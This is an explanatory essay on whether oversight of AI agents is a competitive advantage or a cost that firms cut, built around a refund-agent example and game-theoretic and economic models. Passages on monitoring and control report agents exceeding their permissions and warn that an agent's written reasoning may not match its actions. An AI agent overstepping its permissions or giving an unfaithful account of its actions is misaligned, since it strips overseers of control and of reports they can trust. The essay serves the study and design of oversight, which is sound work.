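# Safety Infrastructure for AI Agents: Competitive Moat or Race-to-the-Bottom Cost?

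## AI agents and the systems that oversee them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools, for example to edit files, send messages or make payments. Companies that deploy agents surround them with an oversight layer of permissions, checks on actions, logs, monitoring, human approval and outside testing. This layer costs money, and parts of it make the agent slower or less useful. Whether a firm recovers the cost depends on its market. Oversight can become a moat, or lasting advantage, if rivals cannot copy it cheaply. If every buyer demands it, it becomes an entry requirement that favours no seller. If buyers cannot tell good oversight from bad, or the harm falls on others, competition may start a race to the bottom, in which each firm cuts safety because its rivals might, though all would do better if none did.

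### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a great deal of existing text. A chatbot uses such a model to answer questions. If a customer tells an online shop's chatbot that a kettle arrived cracked, the chatbot explains the returns policy, and a clerk then looks up the order and issues the refund. If the shop uses an agent instead, the agent reads the complaint, finds the order, checks the complaint against the policy, calls a payment tool to issue the refund and emails a confirmation, all without a clerk.

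OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* counts a program as an agent only if a language model directs the steps of its workflow. The agent runs in a loop in which the model names a tool and its inputs, ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool, an error occurs, or the number of turns reaches a limit.

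According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), how much an agent can do depends on the range of actions its tools and permissions allow and on how far it works out its own steps instead of following a script. A chatbot's mistakes are limited to what it writes, but a refund agent can pay the wrong person, exceed its authority, treat some groups of customers worse than others, show one customer another's address, or overload the payment system with requests. It can also repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices.

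Many large companies have moved past trials of AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), based on McKinsey's annual survey in May and June, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. *The Agent Economy Is Scaling Faster Than It Can Be Metered* (2026), based on a July survey by the market research firm IDC, used a lower threshold and found that 95% of enterprises had at least one agent workflow in live use, and 43% had one in customer service.

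### The parts of an oversight layer

The shop first gives the agent its own account, separate from any employee's, and names a person or department responsible for it. It then sets the account's permissions. The refund agent can read the current customer's orders and call the refund tool, but it has no access to payroll, prices or full card numbers. IMDA advises firms to grant only the access the task needs, and never more than the person authorising the agent has. Tight permissions rule out whole kinds of accident, since an agent without access to payroll cannot leak it. They take engineering time, because most login systems assume a single person with a fixed set of rights. They also make the agent somewhat less useful. If a customer has two accounts, for example, an agent that isn't allowed to merge them must pass the case to a clerk. Firms often get the limits wrong. In Cloud Security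 Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 53% of organisations reported agents that had exceeded their intended permissions, though Zenity, which sells security for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

An agent with permission to issue refunds can still issue wrong ones, so separate software checks each request before it reaches the payment tool. It confirms that the order exists, that the refund is no larger than the price, and that the shop hasn't already refunded the order. Fixed rules can handle these checks cheaply and consistently, and IMDA prefers them, especially for higher-risk actions. Judging whether a customer's message looks like attempted fraud is less clear-cut and may need a second AI model. OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change data or only read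 it, whether someone can undo its actions, and how much money is at stake, then applying the extra checks to the high-risk tools.

Checks by a model use computing power, and how much they add to costs depends heavily on the engineering. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, cite the filters that the developer Anthropic uses to detect policy violations in its models' outputs. These once added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut that to about 1% by running a light check on everything and the expensive analysis only on the small share that the light check flagged. IDC puts average monthly spending on running agents at $117,558 among enterprises that can see their own costs. At that level of spending, 23% is about $27,000 a month and 1% is under $1,200. Anthropic's filters screen text rather than payments, so the percentages are only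 a rough guide for the shop. Checks also make agents less useful, because any rule strict enough to stop bad refunds will delay some honest customers.

Logs record what the agent read, which tools it called and what came back. They do not stop mistakes as they happen, but the shop can use them afterwards to find out which customers received wrong refunds, correct the accounts, settle a dispute or show an auditor what happened. Full logs are expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that for a bank that uses agents to sign up clients, keeping and processing a record of every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractical, especially because the data sits with several companies that do not share it. Logs of customer conversations are also personal data, which the shop must protect. The usual compromise is to record risky actions in detail. In the first version of its framework, from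 January 2026, IMDA told firms to give priority to actions such as financial transactions and changes to database records. The shop would therefore keep a full record of every refund and a less detailed one of questions about delivery dates.

Monitoring means watching that record as it grows for patterns that a check on a single action would miss. If an agent that normally issues forty refunds an hour suddenly issues two hundred, an alert goes off. Depending on how serious the alert is, the shop either looks into it the next morning or halts the agent at once. A halt caused by a false alarm leaves every customer waiting. Most of the expense is staff. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of the staff in security operations centres report burnout. Reviewing an agent's decisions may be harder, because the reviewer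 has to know the business well enough to judge whether a refund outside the policy was a sensible exception or unfair to the next customer with the same complaint.

The shop can require a clerk's approval for the largest refunds, which OpenAI recommends until the agent has earned confidence. Approval guards against expensive mistakes that are hard to reverse. But it also brings back the wages and delays that the agent was supposed to save, and it becomes less effective over time because a clerk who has approved three hundred correct requests in a row tends to stop reading them. IMDA proposes tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take, since a very low rate or a very short time suggests rubber-stamping.

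Firms therefore require human approval for only some of an agent's work. In a case IMDA describes, the automation company Dayos scored each type of request to its internal IT help desk by how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes, so Dayos gives up the benefit of automation for those requests.

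It is unclear how far firms will let AI agents act without human approval. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports surveys by the news site VentureBeat of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% either let agents make some changes to live systems with only automated checks or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. Such a large drop in one month may reflect a difference in who answered as much as any change of mind. *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 75% of respondents to a survey by IBM, which sells AI governance software, said governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action.

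Outside testing takes place before launch and again at intervals. A tester who did not build the agent runs it in a copy of the shop's systems, with invented customers and orders, and checks whether it finishes the task, keeps to the refund policy, sends the right cases to a clerk and calls the right tool with the right inputs. An agent can behave differently each time it gets the same request, so IMDA tells firms to repeat tests many times and to examine the whole sequence of steps as well as the final answer. Testing catches faults that the builders did not think to look for. The shop pays for the tester and a realistic copy of its systems, and testing adds some weeks of delay. Some of this expense and delay recurs whenever the vendor changes the underlying model.

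Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* describes oversight products that take planning away from the agent altogether and give it one approved step at a time. Forrester objects that the buyer then loses the ability that justified buying an agent. This may hardly matter for tasks like refunding damaged goods, where a script covers most cases, but it matters a good deal for work whose steps nobody can write down beforehand.

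Few organisations can monitor most of their AI agents, detect problems and recover from them. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) covers a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders by EY, an accounting and consulting firm, with Oxford Economics. Only 6% said their organisations had all three capabilities across most or all of their agents, while 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions. EY also found that 99% had at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that required intervention. EY sells advice on managing these risks. The other 94% includes any organisation with only two of the three capabilities, or with all three for only some of its agents, so these organisations do not necessarily lack oversight.

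### Independent of whom?

Companies that sell oversight of AI agents often call it independent, which can mean separate from the agent itself, from the company that supplied the agent or its model, or from the department that uses the agent.

A control is independent of the agent if it works whatever the agent does. If the shop instructs the agent never to refund more than $200, the limit holds only while the agent follows its instructions, but a cap inside the payment system holds even if the agent ignores them. Evidence about the agent's actions should also be independent of it. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so a reviewer needs the payment record as well as the agent's own account. This kind of independence is mostly a matter of sound engineering, and an agent vendor can build it in.

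Independence from the vendor is harder to get. A shop that buys its refund agent often gets a dashboard from the same company, which wants the contract renewed. Forrester points out that the buyer of a third-party agent receives claims about its behaviour but no evidence of how that behaviour comes about. The shop can run its own checks and logs, or buy them from a separate oversight vendor. The research firm Gartner expects large companies to need "guardian agents", AI agents that supervise other agents across every platform a company uses. Orchid Security, which sells oversight products, quotes this view in an article in The Hacker News. An outside overseer usually sees less of the agent's inner workings than the vendor does. It may also run on the same underlying model as the agent, in which case it still depends on that model's developer and may share the agent's blind spots.

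Independence from the business unit depends on who inside the company controls the agent's oversight. The head of customer service is responsible for waiting times and staff costs. If she also sets the approval threshold and grades the agent's errors, she has reason to be lenient on both. In IMDA's model division of duties, the security team defines baseline safeguards and attacks the system to find weaknesses. But even this government framework leaves testing before launch and monitoring afterwards to the product team, which also builds the agent.

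A control can be independent in one way but not in others. The vendor's built-in refund cap is independent only of the agent. The shop's risk department is separate from the vendor and customer service but answers to the shop's management, which will matter to an insurer that has to rely on what the department says. Outside auditors, such as those who write SOC 2 reports on how service companies protect customer data, are independent of the company they examine, but that company pays their fee.

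### Who pays and who benefits

Seven parties have a stake in the refund agent. One company can fill several of these roles. For example, a shop that builds its own agent is both vendor and deployer.

| Party | Role in the example | What it pays | What it gains from oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the language model | Safety work on the model | Sales to cautious customers |
| Agent vendor | Builds the refund agent and sells it | Built-in controls, testing | Contracts, fewer disputes |
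| Deployer | The shop | Subscriptions, reviewers' wages, delay | Fewer wrong refunds and leaks |
| Oversight vendor | Sells checks or monitoring | Development of its product | Fees |
| Auditor | Examines the controls and reports on them | Staff time, and its reputation if it errs | Fees |
| Insurer | Covers some of the shop's losses | Claims | Fewer claims |
| Outsider | Has no part in the sale or use of the agent | Nothing towards oversight | Protection from harm |

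The deployer pays for most of the oversight, directly or through the price of the agent. It also loses money when the agent refunds too much, so it has good reason to pay for a check on the amount. But if the kettle was a gift and the agent reveals the recipient's home address to a stranger, the harm falls on someone who is not the shop's customer and never dealt with the agent. The shop loses money only if a court, a regulator, a contract or bad publicity imposes a cost on it. Until then, its spending to protect the address benefits someone else.

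## How to tell a moat from an entry requirement or a cost that gets cut

An oversight layer costs its vendor about the same whether it wins customers for ten years, for six months or not at all. The outcome depends on how buyers and rivals respond, which is partly visible in prices, contract wins and spending.

A moat has to last, so the evidence for one would be a price premium over otherwise similar agents, or a higher win rate (the share of its bids that a vendor wins), that persists after rivals have had time to respond. Oversight also has to be the cause, since a vendor with a famous name or a more capable model can charge more for those reasons alone. The evidence that oversight is the cause would be stronger if the same vendor won more often among buyers who examine oversight than among those who ignore it.

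A selling point wins customers only until rivals copy it, and the premium shrinks as they launch the same feature. Because it looks exactly like a moat at first, one good year of sales is not enough to tell which of the two a vendor has.

You can recognize an entry requirement because nearly every vendor has it and customers don't pay extra for it. Its value is easy to underrate because it lies only in letting a vendor make bids it otherwise couldn't.

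In a race to the bottom, firms spend less on oversight as competition gets tougher, protection falls too, and the firms end up worse off than if all of them had kept up their spending. Lower spending alone isn't enough evidence, because it can have a harmless cause, such as the better engineering that made Anthropic's output filters cheaper.

### A game with two vendors

Suppose two vendors sell refund agents to shops, and each earns 100 if neither invests in oversight. Oversight costs a vendor 10 and saves its buyers e in losses such as mistaken refunds. Buyers can see this saving and pay the vendor e more for the agent. If only one vendor invests, sales worth s also move to it from the other. If oversight slows the agent down or delays its launch, s can be negative, meaning the investing vendor loses sales. If both invest, no sales move. The table gives one vendor's earnings.

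| | Rival invests | Rival does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor invests | 90 + e | 90 + e + s |
| Vendor does not invest | 100 − s | 100 |

If the rival does not invest, investing pays when 90 + e + s is more than 100, or e + s is more than 10. If the rival invests, investing pays when 90 + e is more than 100 − s, which is the same condition. A vendor therefore doesn't need to guess what its rival will do.

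If e = 12 and s = −5, oversight is worth having because it saves buyers 12 and costs 10. But a vendor that invests alone loses 5 in sales to its faster rival, so it earns 97 while the rival earns 105. Because e + s is only 7, less than the cost of 10, neither invests and both earn 100. This is a race to the bottom, since both would have earned 102 if both had invested.

The values e = 4 and s = 8 might describe a market where large shops have begun to turn away any agent without detailed logs. Because e + s is 12, both vendors invest, their sales stay the same, and each earns 94. Oversight has become an entry requirement. Both vendors earned more before anyone offered it, but a vendor that dropped it now would earn only 92. If one vendor invests a year before the other, oversight is a selling point for that year, and the vendor earns 102 before falling to 94.

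If e and s stay the same but the rival's cost is 25, perhaps because its agent runs on old software that records very little, the rival doesn't invest, because investing would bring it only 12. The first vendor invests and earns 102, while the rival earns 92. This advantage is a moat, and it lasts until the rival's cost falls below 12.

Vendors can spend little on oversight without being in a race to the bottom. If e = 4 and s = 0, neither vendor invests, and if both did, they would earn 94 instead of 100. They therefore have reason to oppose a law that requires oversight, whereas vendors in a race to the bottom should welcome one. Firms' lobbying may be better evidence of a race to the bottom than their spending.

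These payoffs leave out harm to outsiders. Suppose the same oversight would also spare outsiders 50 in harm from leaked addresses. The table would not change. With e = 4 and s = 0, the vendors save 10 each by leaving out a control that would have prevented 54 in losses. This is not strictly a race to the bottom, because the vendors lose nothing by it and so have no reason to fix it among themselves. Counting outsiders can also change the verdict on the entry requirement, where vendors spend 10 to save their buyers 4, which is a waste of money unless somebody else benefits.

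### Why competition might drive safety down

The game takes s as given. The race argument is an explanation of why s would be negative and how far firms would then go. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put it in mathematical form for teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Their premises are these:

1. Precautions slow a team down. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, which runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
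2. The team with the highest score wins, and the others get nothing built.
3. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.
4. Each team would rather win than see a rival succeed. The strength of this preference, which they call enmity, runs from 0 (a team does not care who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).
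5. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose, with no binding agreement among them.

Under these assumptions, each team cuts its precautions a little because the others have, until a further cut would add more risk than it is worth. Suppose each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, so that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as the largest possible gap in capability, and no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. Two teams with enmity 1 then each settle on a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If enmity is only 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but five still run a 60% risk.

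Surprisingly, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams with enmity 1 know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts corners on safety to stay ahead.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a later model in which firms race once the market is large enough, even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. In the same model, splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety to speed.

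The second premise doesn't fit the market for refund agents well, because many vendors can win contracts in the same year and an unhappy shop can often switch agents. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, makes a version of the argument that doesn't require a single winner. It assumes that responsible development takes time and money that a company may never recover through sales or avoided lawsuits, and that coming first is worth more than coming second, and second more than third. It also assumes that the usual rewards for safety, which in most industries come from customers, liability and regulation, are weak. For AI, customers struggle to judge how safe a product is, much of the harm falls on third parties, and in 2019 there was little regulation aimed at AI. Under these conditions a company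 gains by moving resources from safety to speed. That pushes its rivals down the ranking, so they do the same. The companies end up ranked roughly as they would have been anyway, but with riskier products.

Askell and colleagues admit that the premise about coming first may be false. A late entrant can copy the leader's research and wait to see what regulators decide, and some studies find that these advantages often outweigh those of being early. The premise about regulation is somewhat out of date. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage the risks of general-purpose AI were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. This matters because law is a large part of Askell and colleagues' answer to the objection that drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet do not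 race to the bottom. They think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

We can apply their condition for cooperation to the race to the bottom in the two-vendor game. A company should invest if it expects to earn more by investing than by cutting, given the probability p that its rival invests. With e = 12 and s = −5, investing earns 102 if the rival also invests and 97 if not, while cutting earns 105 or 100. Cutting earns 3 more whatever p is, so trusting the rival to invest doesn't change the company's best choice. A fine of 4 for cutting would make investing the better choice.

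Repeated dealings might also help, and Askell and colleagues expect them to make cooperation easier. If both vendors have been investing, each earns 102 a year, and one that stops earns 105 in the first year. Once its rival stops too, both earn 100, so the vendor that stopped first earns 2 less each year than if both had kept investing, and by the third year it is worse off overall. But this only works if the rival notices, and a vendor that quietly halves its monitoring staff can go on earning 105 for a long time.

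Competition can also push safety up. Askell and colleagues point out that firms in a price war would end it if they could all agree to, but customers gain from it. The entry requirement in the game works the same way, because both vendors would drop oversight if they could agree to. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) derives a similar result for firms that build on another company's model. Competition generally makes these firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the model's provider may invest too little.

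Experimental evidence for the race argument is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played in pairs, choosing between a safe and an unsafe step each round. The unsafe step moved them 50% further and paid more immediately, but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but it made no difference whether the maximum was 60% or 90%. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe step when their opponent had just done so. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind, although this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Both findings came from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. Every participant faced a rival under the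 same rules, so the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less careful than they would have been alone. It does suggest that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another, as the ratchet requires.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's chief executive is the best-known defender of the opposite view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the company aims to get AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how this is supposed to work. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and some job candidates choose the company because of it. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

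This contradicts the premise that a more careful company loses ground to its rivals. In the game, it is a claim that s is positive. It does not affect the rest of the race argument, and Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom and that a leading safety-minded company also speeds up the whole field.

If the race to the top works, rivals copy the leader's practice until it becomes an entry requirement, and the leader loses its advantage. A company that cares about the industry's safety may want exactly that, but investors should not expect the practice to remain a moat.

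It is hard to establish whether this works. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reported the hope that Anthropic's pledge to hold back models until it had adequate safeguards would press competitors into similar commitments, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. The commentary *Two Anthropics* objects that large labs facing similar regulatory pressure may have arrived at similar policies on their own. It would help to know whether practices spread faster between companies that compete for the same recruits and customers than between companies that do not. Some evidence suggests that the public rewards principle. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) noted that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts after it stood up to the Pentagon, but those customers were responding to a public quarrel and had not inspected anyone's controls.

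A more basic objection is that a push towards safety may not reach every developer. *Don't rely on a race to the top* grants that customers get upset when models are unreliable and that companies then hurry to fix them. But making sure that nobody acts unsafely requires every relevant developer to adopt good enough practices. This hardly matters to a shop, which can pick a careful vendor, but it matters a great deal to a stranger whose address is leaked by an agent they did not choose.

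*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) roughly estimates the limits of setting an example. In its model, three AI labs race through a dangerous period of development, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, the other two slow only partly and the risk falls to 57%. If a common rule holds all three to that pace, the risk falls to 6%. The inputs are illustrative, and the 75% in particular is one group's judgment, so the gap between 57% and 6% is more informative than either figure. The model also leaves out the recruits and customers that Amodei's argument relies on.

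The strategy can also change the company that follows it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, written after leaving Anthropic, Zarkesh (2026) argues that people who believe their company is the most responsible have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. If that is right, a firm may weaken its own safety practices to keep the lead it wants to use to raise the industry's standards. Amodei now thinks investing in safety is not enough unless progress also slows, and he wants companies and governments to coordinate on the pace.

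### A moat that makes nobody safer

In the game, the vendor with a moat earned 102 because oversight would have cost its rival 25. The result would be the same whatever made the rival's cost high, and a vendor may be able to raise that cost itself. Suppose both vendors can provide oversight for 10, so both do, and each earns 94. One then signs an exclusive contract with the only testing firm that shops trust, which raises the other's cost to 25, and the other gives up on oversight. The first now earns 102 minus the price of the contract, so it gains if the contract costs less than 8. It now has a moat, and fewer shops have oversight than before.

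*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) sets out the general conditions under which a dominant firm gains from raising costs across its industry. When everyone's costs rise, the dominant firm's small competitors sell less at any given price, which pushes the market price up. The dominant firm profits as long as the price rises by more than its own average cost. Unlike a firm that sells at a loss to drive out rivals, it doesn't have to lose money first, and it can profit even if its rivals stay in the market.

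One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals at almost no cost to the firm that wanted it. Suppose a law requires an accredited tester to review every new installation of an agent. A large vendor with its own accredited staff pays $200 per review, while small vendors pay an outside firm $1,000. If the small vendors can easily expand or shrink their sales, the price of an installed agent rises by about $1,000, and the large vendor makes an extra $800 on every sale it keeps, whether or not the reviews find any faults.

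This gives buyers and lawmakers a reason to look closely when a large company asks for stricter rules. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, or bending public rules to its own advantage. The theory cannot prove such accusations, because a rule that burdens small firms more than large ones may still prevent a lot of harm, and a vendor in a race to the bottom would ask for the same rule for honest reasons.

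Scheffman himself later warned against reading too much into the theory. In *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, he and Higgins point out that much ordinary competition leaves rivals worse off without harming customers, and that the theory offers little help in telling it apart from conduct that does harm them. Scheffman had learned this as a young economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, on a case that accused the big oil companies of squeezing independent petrol sellers. In their own documents, the companies repeatedly worried about the independents and hinted at shutting them out. Yet the independents were gaining market share, largely because the big companies were selling them their surplus. For a standard on AI agents, the corresponding facts would be whether small vendors lose market share after it takes effect, whether prices rise, and whether bad refunds and leaked addresses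 become rarer.

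## When the customer bears the harm

When an AI agent that handles refunds pays out too much, the shop loses money. When it pays too little, the customer loses money but can complain, claim the difference and shop elsewhere. Either way, much of the harm becomes a cost to a firm that could have prevented it, which gives that firm a reason to pay for oversight even if no law requires it and no rival does the same.

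### How much protection is worth buying

The usual starting point is *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), which models how much a firm should spend to protect its computer systems from attack. Let L be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that someone attacks, and let v be the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on protection. The expected loss is then vL. Spending z lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), so the firm's net gain is [v − S(z, v)]L − z. Each extra dollar reduces the expected loss by less than the one before, and the firm should stop when one more dollar would reduce it by exactly a dollar.

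The same reasoning applies to mistakes. Suppose a shop expects to lose $400,000 a year to wrong refunds, and spending z dollars on oversight reduces that to 400,000 ÷ (1 + z/100,000). The first $100,000 halves the loss, which saves $200,000. A second $100,000 would save only about $67,000. The shop should stop at $100,000, a quarter of the original expected loss, and accept the remaining $200,000 of wrong refunds.

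For curves of this shape, no firm should spend more than a quarter of its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb prove that for two broad families of curves the limit is 1/e, or about 37%, and the best amount is often much lower. If the shop expected to lose $100,000 or less, it should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would save no more than a dollar.

In one of the two families, protection becomes very expensive when an attack is almost sure to succeed. In one of their examples, with L at $400,000, spending is justified only if the chance of success is between roughly 10% and 70%. Above that range, the firm is better off accepting the loss or, in the case of an agent, leaving the task to a clerk.

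*Gordon-Loeb Model for Investing in Information Security* (2007), from the Robert H. Smith School of Business, describes spending more than 37% of the expected loss as generally uneconomical. It reports that tests in several settings have at least partly confirmed the model, though it comes from the university where both economists worked. The expected loss can be far smaller than the loss if the worst happens. A 10% chance of losing $4 million is an expected loss of $400,000, so the limit is about $147,000. The limit also assumes that a firm can buy protection in small amounts. A $300,000 monitoring system that can't be bought in parts and would prevent the entire $400,000 loss is worth buying, even though it costs 75% of the expected loss.

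A shop that spends little and still issues many wrong refunds may therefore be spending the right amount for itself, though the firm in this model has no rivals.

### What rivals change

Tsoy adds the rivals. In his model, one developer supplies a language model to several competing firms, which we can take to be shops with refund agents. They act in this order:

1. The developer decides how much safety work to do on the model.
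2. Each shop bargains separately with the developer over the fee for using it.
3. Each shop decides how much safety work to add for its own agent.
4. The shops compete by choosing how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy all of it.

Everyone looks ahead, so the developer knows how the later steps will go when it chooses its safety work. Only the shops bear the losses from accidents, through lost reputation or penalties.

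A shop's cost per sale is a + b/N^β, where N is the total safety work behind its agent. Tsoy measures N in training examples, but his results are much the same for any safety work that reduces accidents with diminishing returns. The curve is mathematically identical to one of Gordon and Loeb's.

A shop gains from one more example as long as the saving on accidents, βbA/N^(β+1), exceeds its price, λ. Setting the two equal gives the level at which the shop stops:

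k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The effect of competition enters through A, the amount by which a shop's profit falls when its cost per sale rises by one unit:

A = 2(2 + γ(m − 2))Mq ÷ [(2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1))], where q = (1 − a − w) ÷ (2 + γ(m − 1))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Cost per sale with a perfectly trained model, including accidents that no training can prevent |
| b | Size of the accident cost that safety work can reduce |
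| β | How quickly accidents fall as safety work increases |
| λ | What one more training example costs the shop |
| m | Number of competing shops |
| γ | How alike their products are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical) |
| M | Size of the market |
| w | Computing cost per sale |
| q | Amount each shop sells to each customer |

The 1 in the formula for q is the highest price any customer would pay. The level k_m includes what the developer has already contributed, so a shop pays only for the rest, or nothing if the developer has contributed more than k_m.

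If β = 1, k_m is the square root of bA/λ, so we can compare markets by comparing A. Suppose two shops sell fairly similar goods, with γ = 0.8. If they agreed to do the amount of safety work that maximised the industry's profit, the formula would have 2Mq ÷ (2 + γ(m − 1)) in place of A. A is larger than this by a factor of (2 + γ(m − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ), which is 2 ÷ 1.2, or 1.67. The square root of 1.67 is 1.29, so each shop does about 29% more safety work than would be best for the two together. This happens because a shop with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more, but some of its extra customers come from its rival and are no gain to the industry.

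If the number of shops rises from two to five, A falls from 0.425 to 0.271, in units of M(1 − a − w). The square root of 0.271/0.425 is 0.80, so each shop does about 20% less safety work. This is because each shop sells 46% less to each customer, so a safer agent saves it money on fewer sales. The reducible part of the accident cost per sale rises by 25%.

These percentages apply to the total safety work behind each agent. If the developer does part of that work, the shop's own spending changes by a larger percentage. For example, if the total falls from 100 to 80 and the developer supplies 40 in both cases, the shop's part falls from 60 to 40, a cut of a third.

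More competition has made each agent less safe, but this is not a race to the bottom. Each of the five shops does 91% more safety work than would maximise the industry's profit, so they would all earn more if they agreed to cut it. In the two-vendor game, this is the case where s is positive, so the more careful firm gains sales.

Customers would lose from such an agreement. Tsoy adds their benefit from lower prices and greater choice to the industry's profit. By this combined measure, the formulas put two shops about 6% below the best level and five shops about 9% above it. The measure leaves out any harm to customers that the firms don't pay for.

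### Why the developer may do too little

Safety work by the developer improves every shop's agent at once, so it is often the cheapest way to prevent accidents. But the developer has to pay for it before negotiating fees with the shops, and each shop then agrees to pay only part of what the work is worth to it.

If both sides have equal bargaining power, the developer keeps half of the gain under a flat subscription. If the shops instead pay by the amount of text the model processes, the developer keeps only about 42% in the two-shop example, because this fee raises the cost of every sale. Tsoy therefore finds that developers invest more under subscriptions.

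The shortfall can be large. Suppose n training examples from the developer are worth √n of a shop's own examples, because they fit the shop's task less well. A developer that keeps half the gain then does only a quarter of the work that would be best for the industry.

This makes agents less safe only if the shops rely entirely on a developer that does too little. If the shops do some safety work of their own, they make up the difference and still reach k_m, but each shop wastefully pays for work the developer could have done once for all of them. With more shops, the developer can charge more customers for the same work, and it may even do more than the industry would want.

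The shops would gain by jointly paying the developer to do more safety work, but each negotiates alone. Making the developer liable for accidents may not help. Tsoy finds that if a law only moves part of the shops' existing liability to the developer, the developer passes the cost back through higher fees and the amount of safety work stays the same. Adding new liability increases safety work if that work can prevent most of the accidents covered. Otherwise, the new liability mainly makes the business less profitable, which can reduce safety work.

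### What minimum standards do

In Tsoy's model, if a regulator sets a minimum safety level for the shops' agents below k_m, nothing changes, because the shops already exceed it. A higher minimum makes agents safer and never leads the developer to do less, but it costs the shops money, and a very strict one may lead them to give up the agent. A minimum for the developer's model also never reduces total safety, because the shops respond by cutting their own safety work by no more than the developer adds. While the shops still do some of the work, a moderate minimum for the developer also raises the industry's total profit, since the developer was doing too little.

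Fines work by raising b. With β = 1, doubling b increases safety work by 41%. All these results assume perfect enforcement.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that brings a product up to some level of safety and a specialist, such as an agent vendor, that then raises it further. Suppose that revenue equals the final safety level, the two companies split it equally, and each pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches 0.50 and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

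Suppose a law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist still complies, because it earns 0.005 by doing all the work and nothing by leaving the market. The developer earns 0.245, more than before, so it stops investing. The law lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49 and eliminates nearly all of the specialist's profit. Letting the two companies renegotiate the split doesn't prevent the fall in safety.

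The models' results differ because the specialist behaves differently in each. In Tsoy's model, the specialist works towards a fixed total, so it does more when the developer does less. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the specialist adds a fixed amount to whatever it receives. Without the law, a developer that did nothing would leave the product at 0.25 and lose half its revenue, a loss the law prevents.

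Which model fits better depends on how agent vendors test. A vendor that keeps testing until its agent makes fewer than one error in a thousand refunds is closer to Tsoy's shops. One that runs the same two weeks of tests on every new model is closer to the specialist. A standard can backfire in this way if it applies only to the vendor and is slightly below what the market already achieves, but not if it is at or above that level.

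A stronger rule for both companies can make both better off. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each earns 0.25, a third more than without regulation. An informal promise couldn't have achieved this, because the specialist moves last and would gain by doing less than it promised.

### What the models leave out

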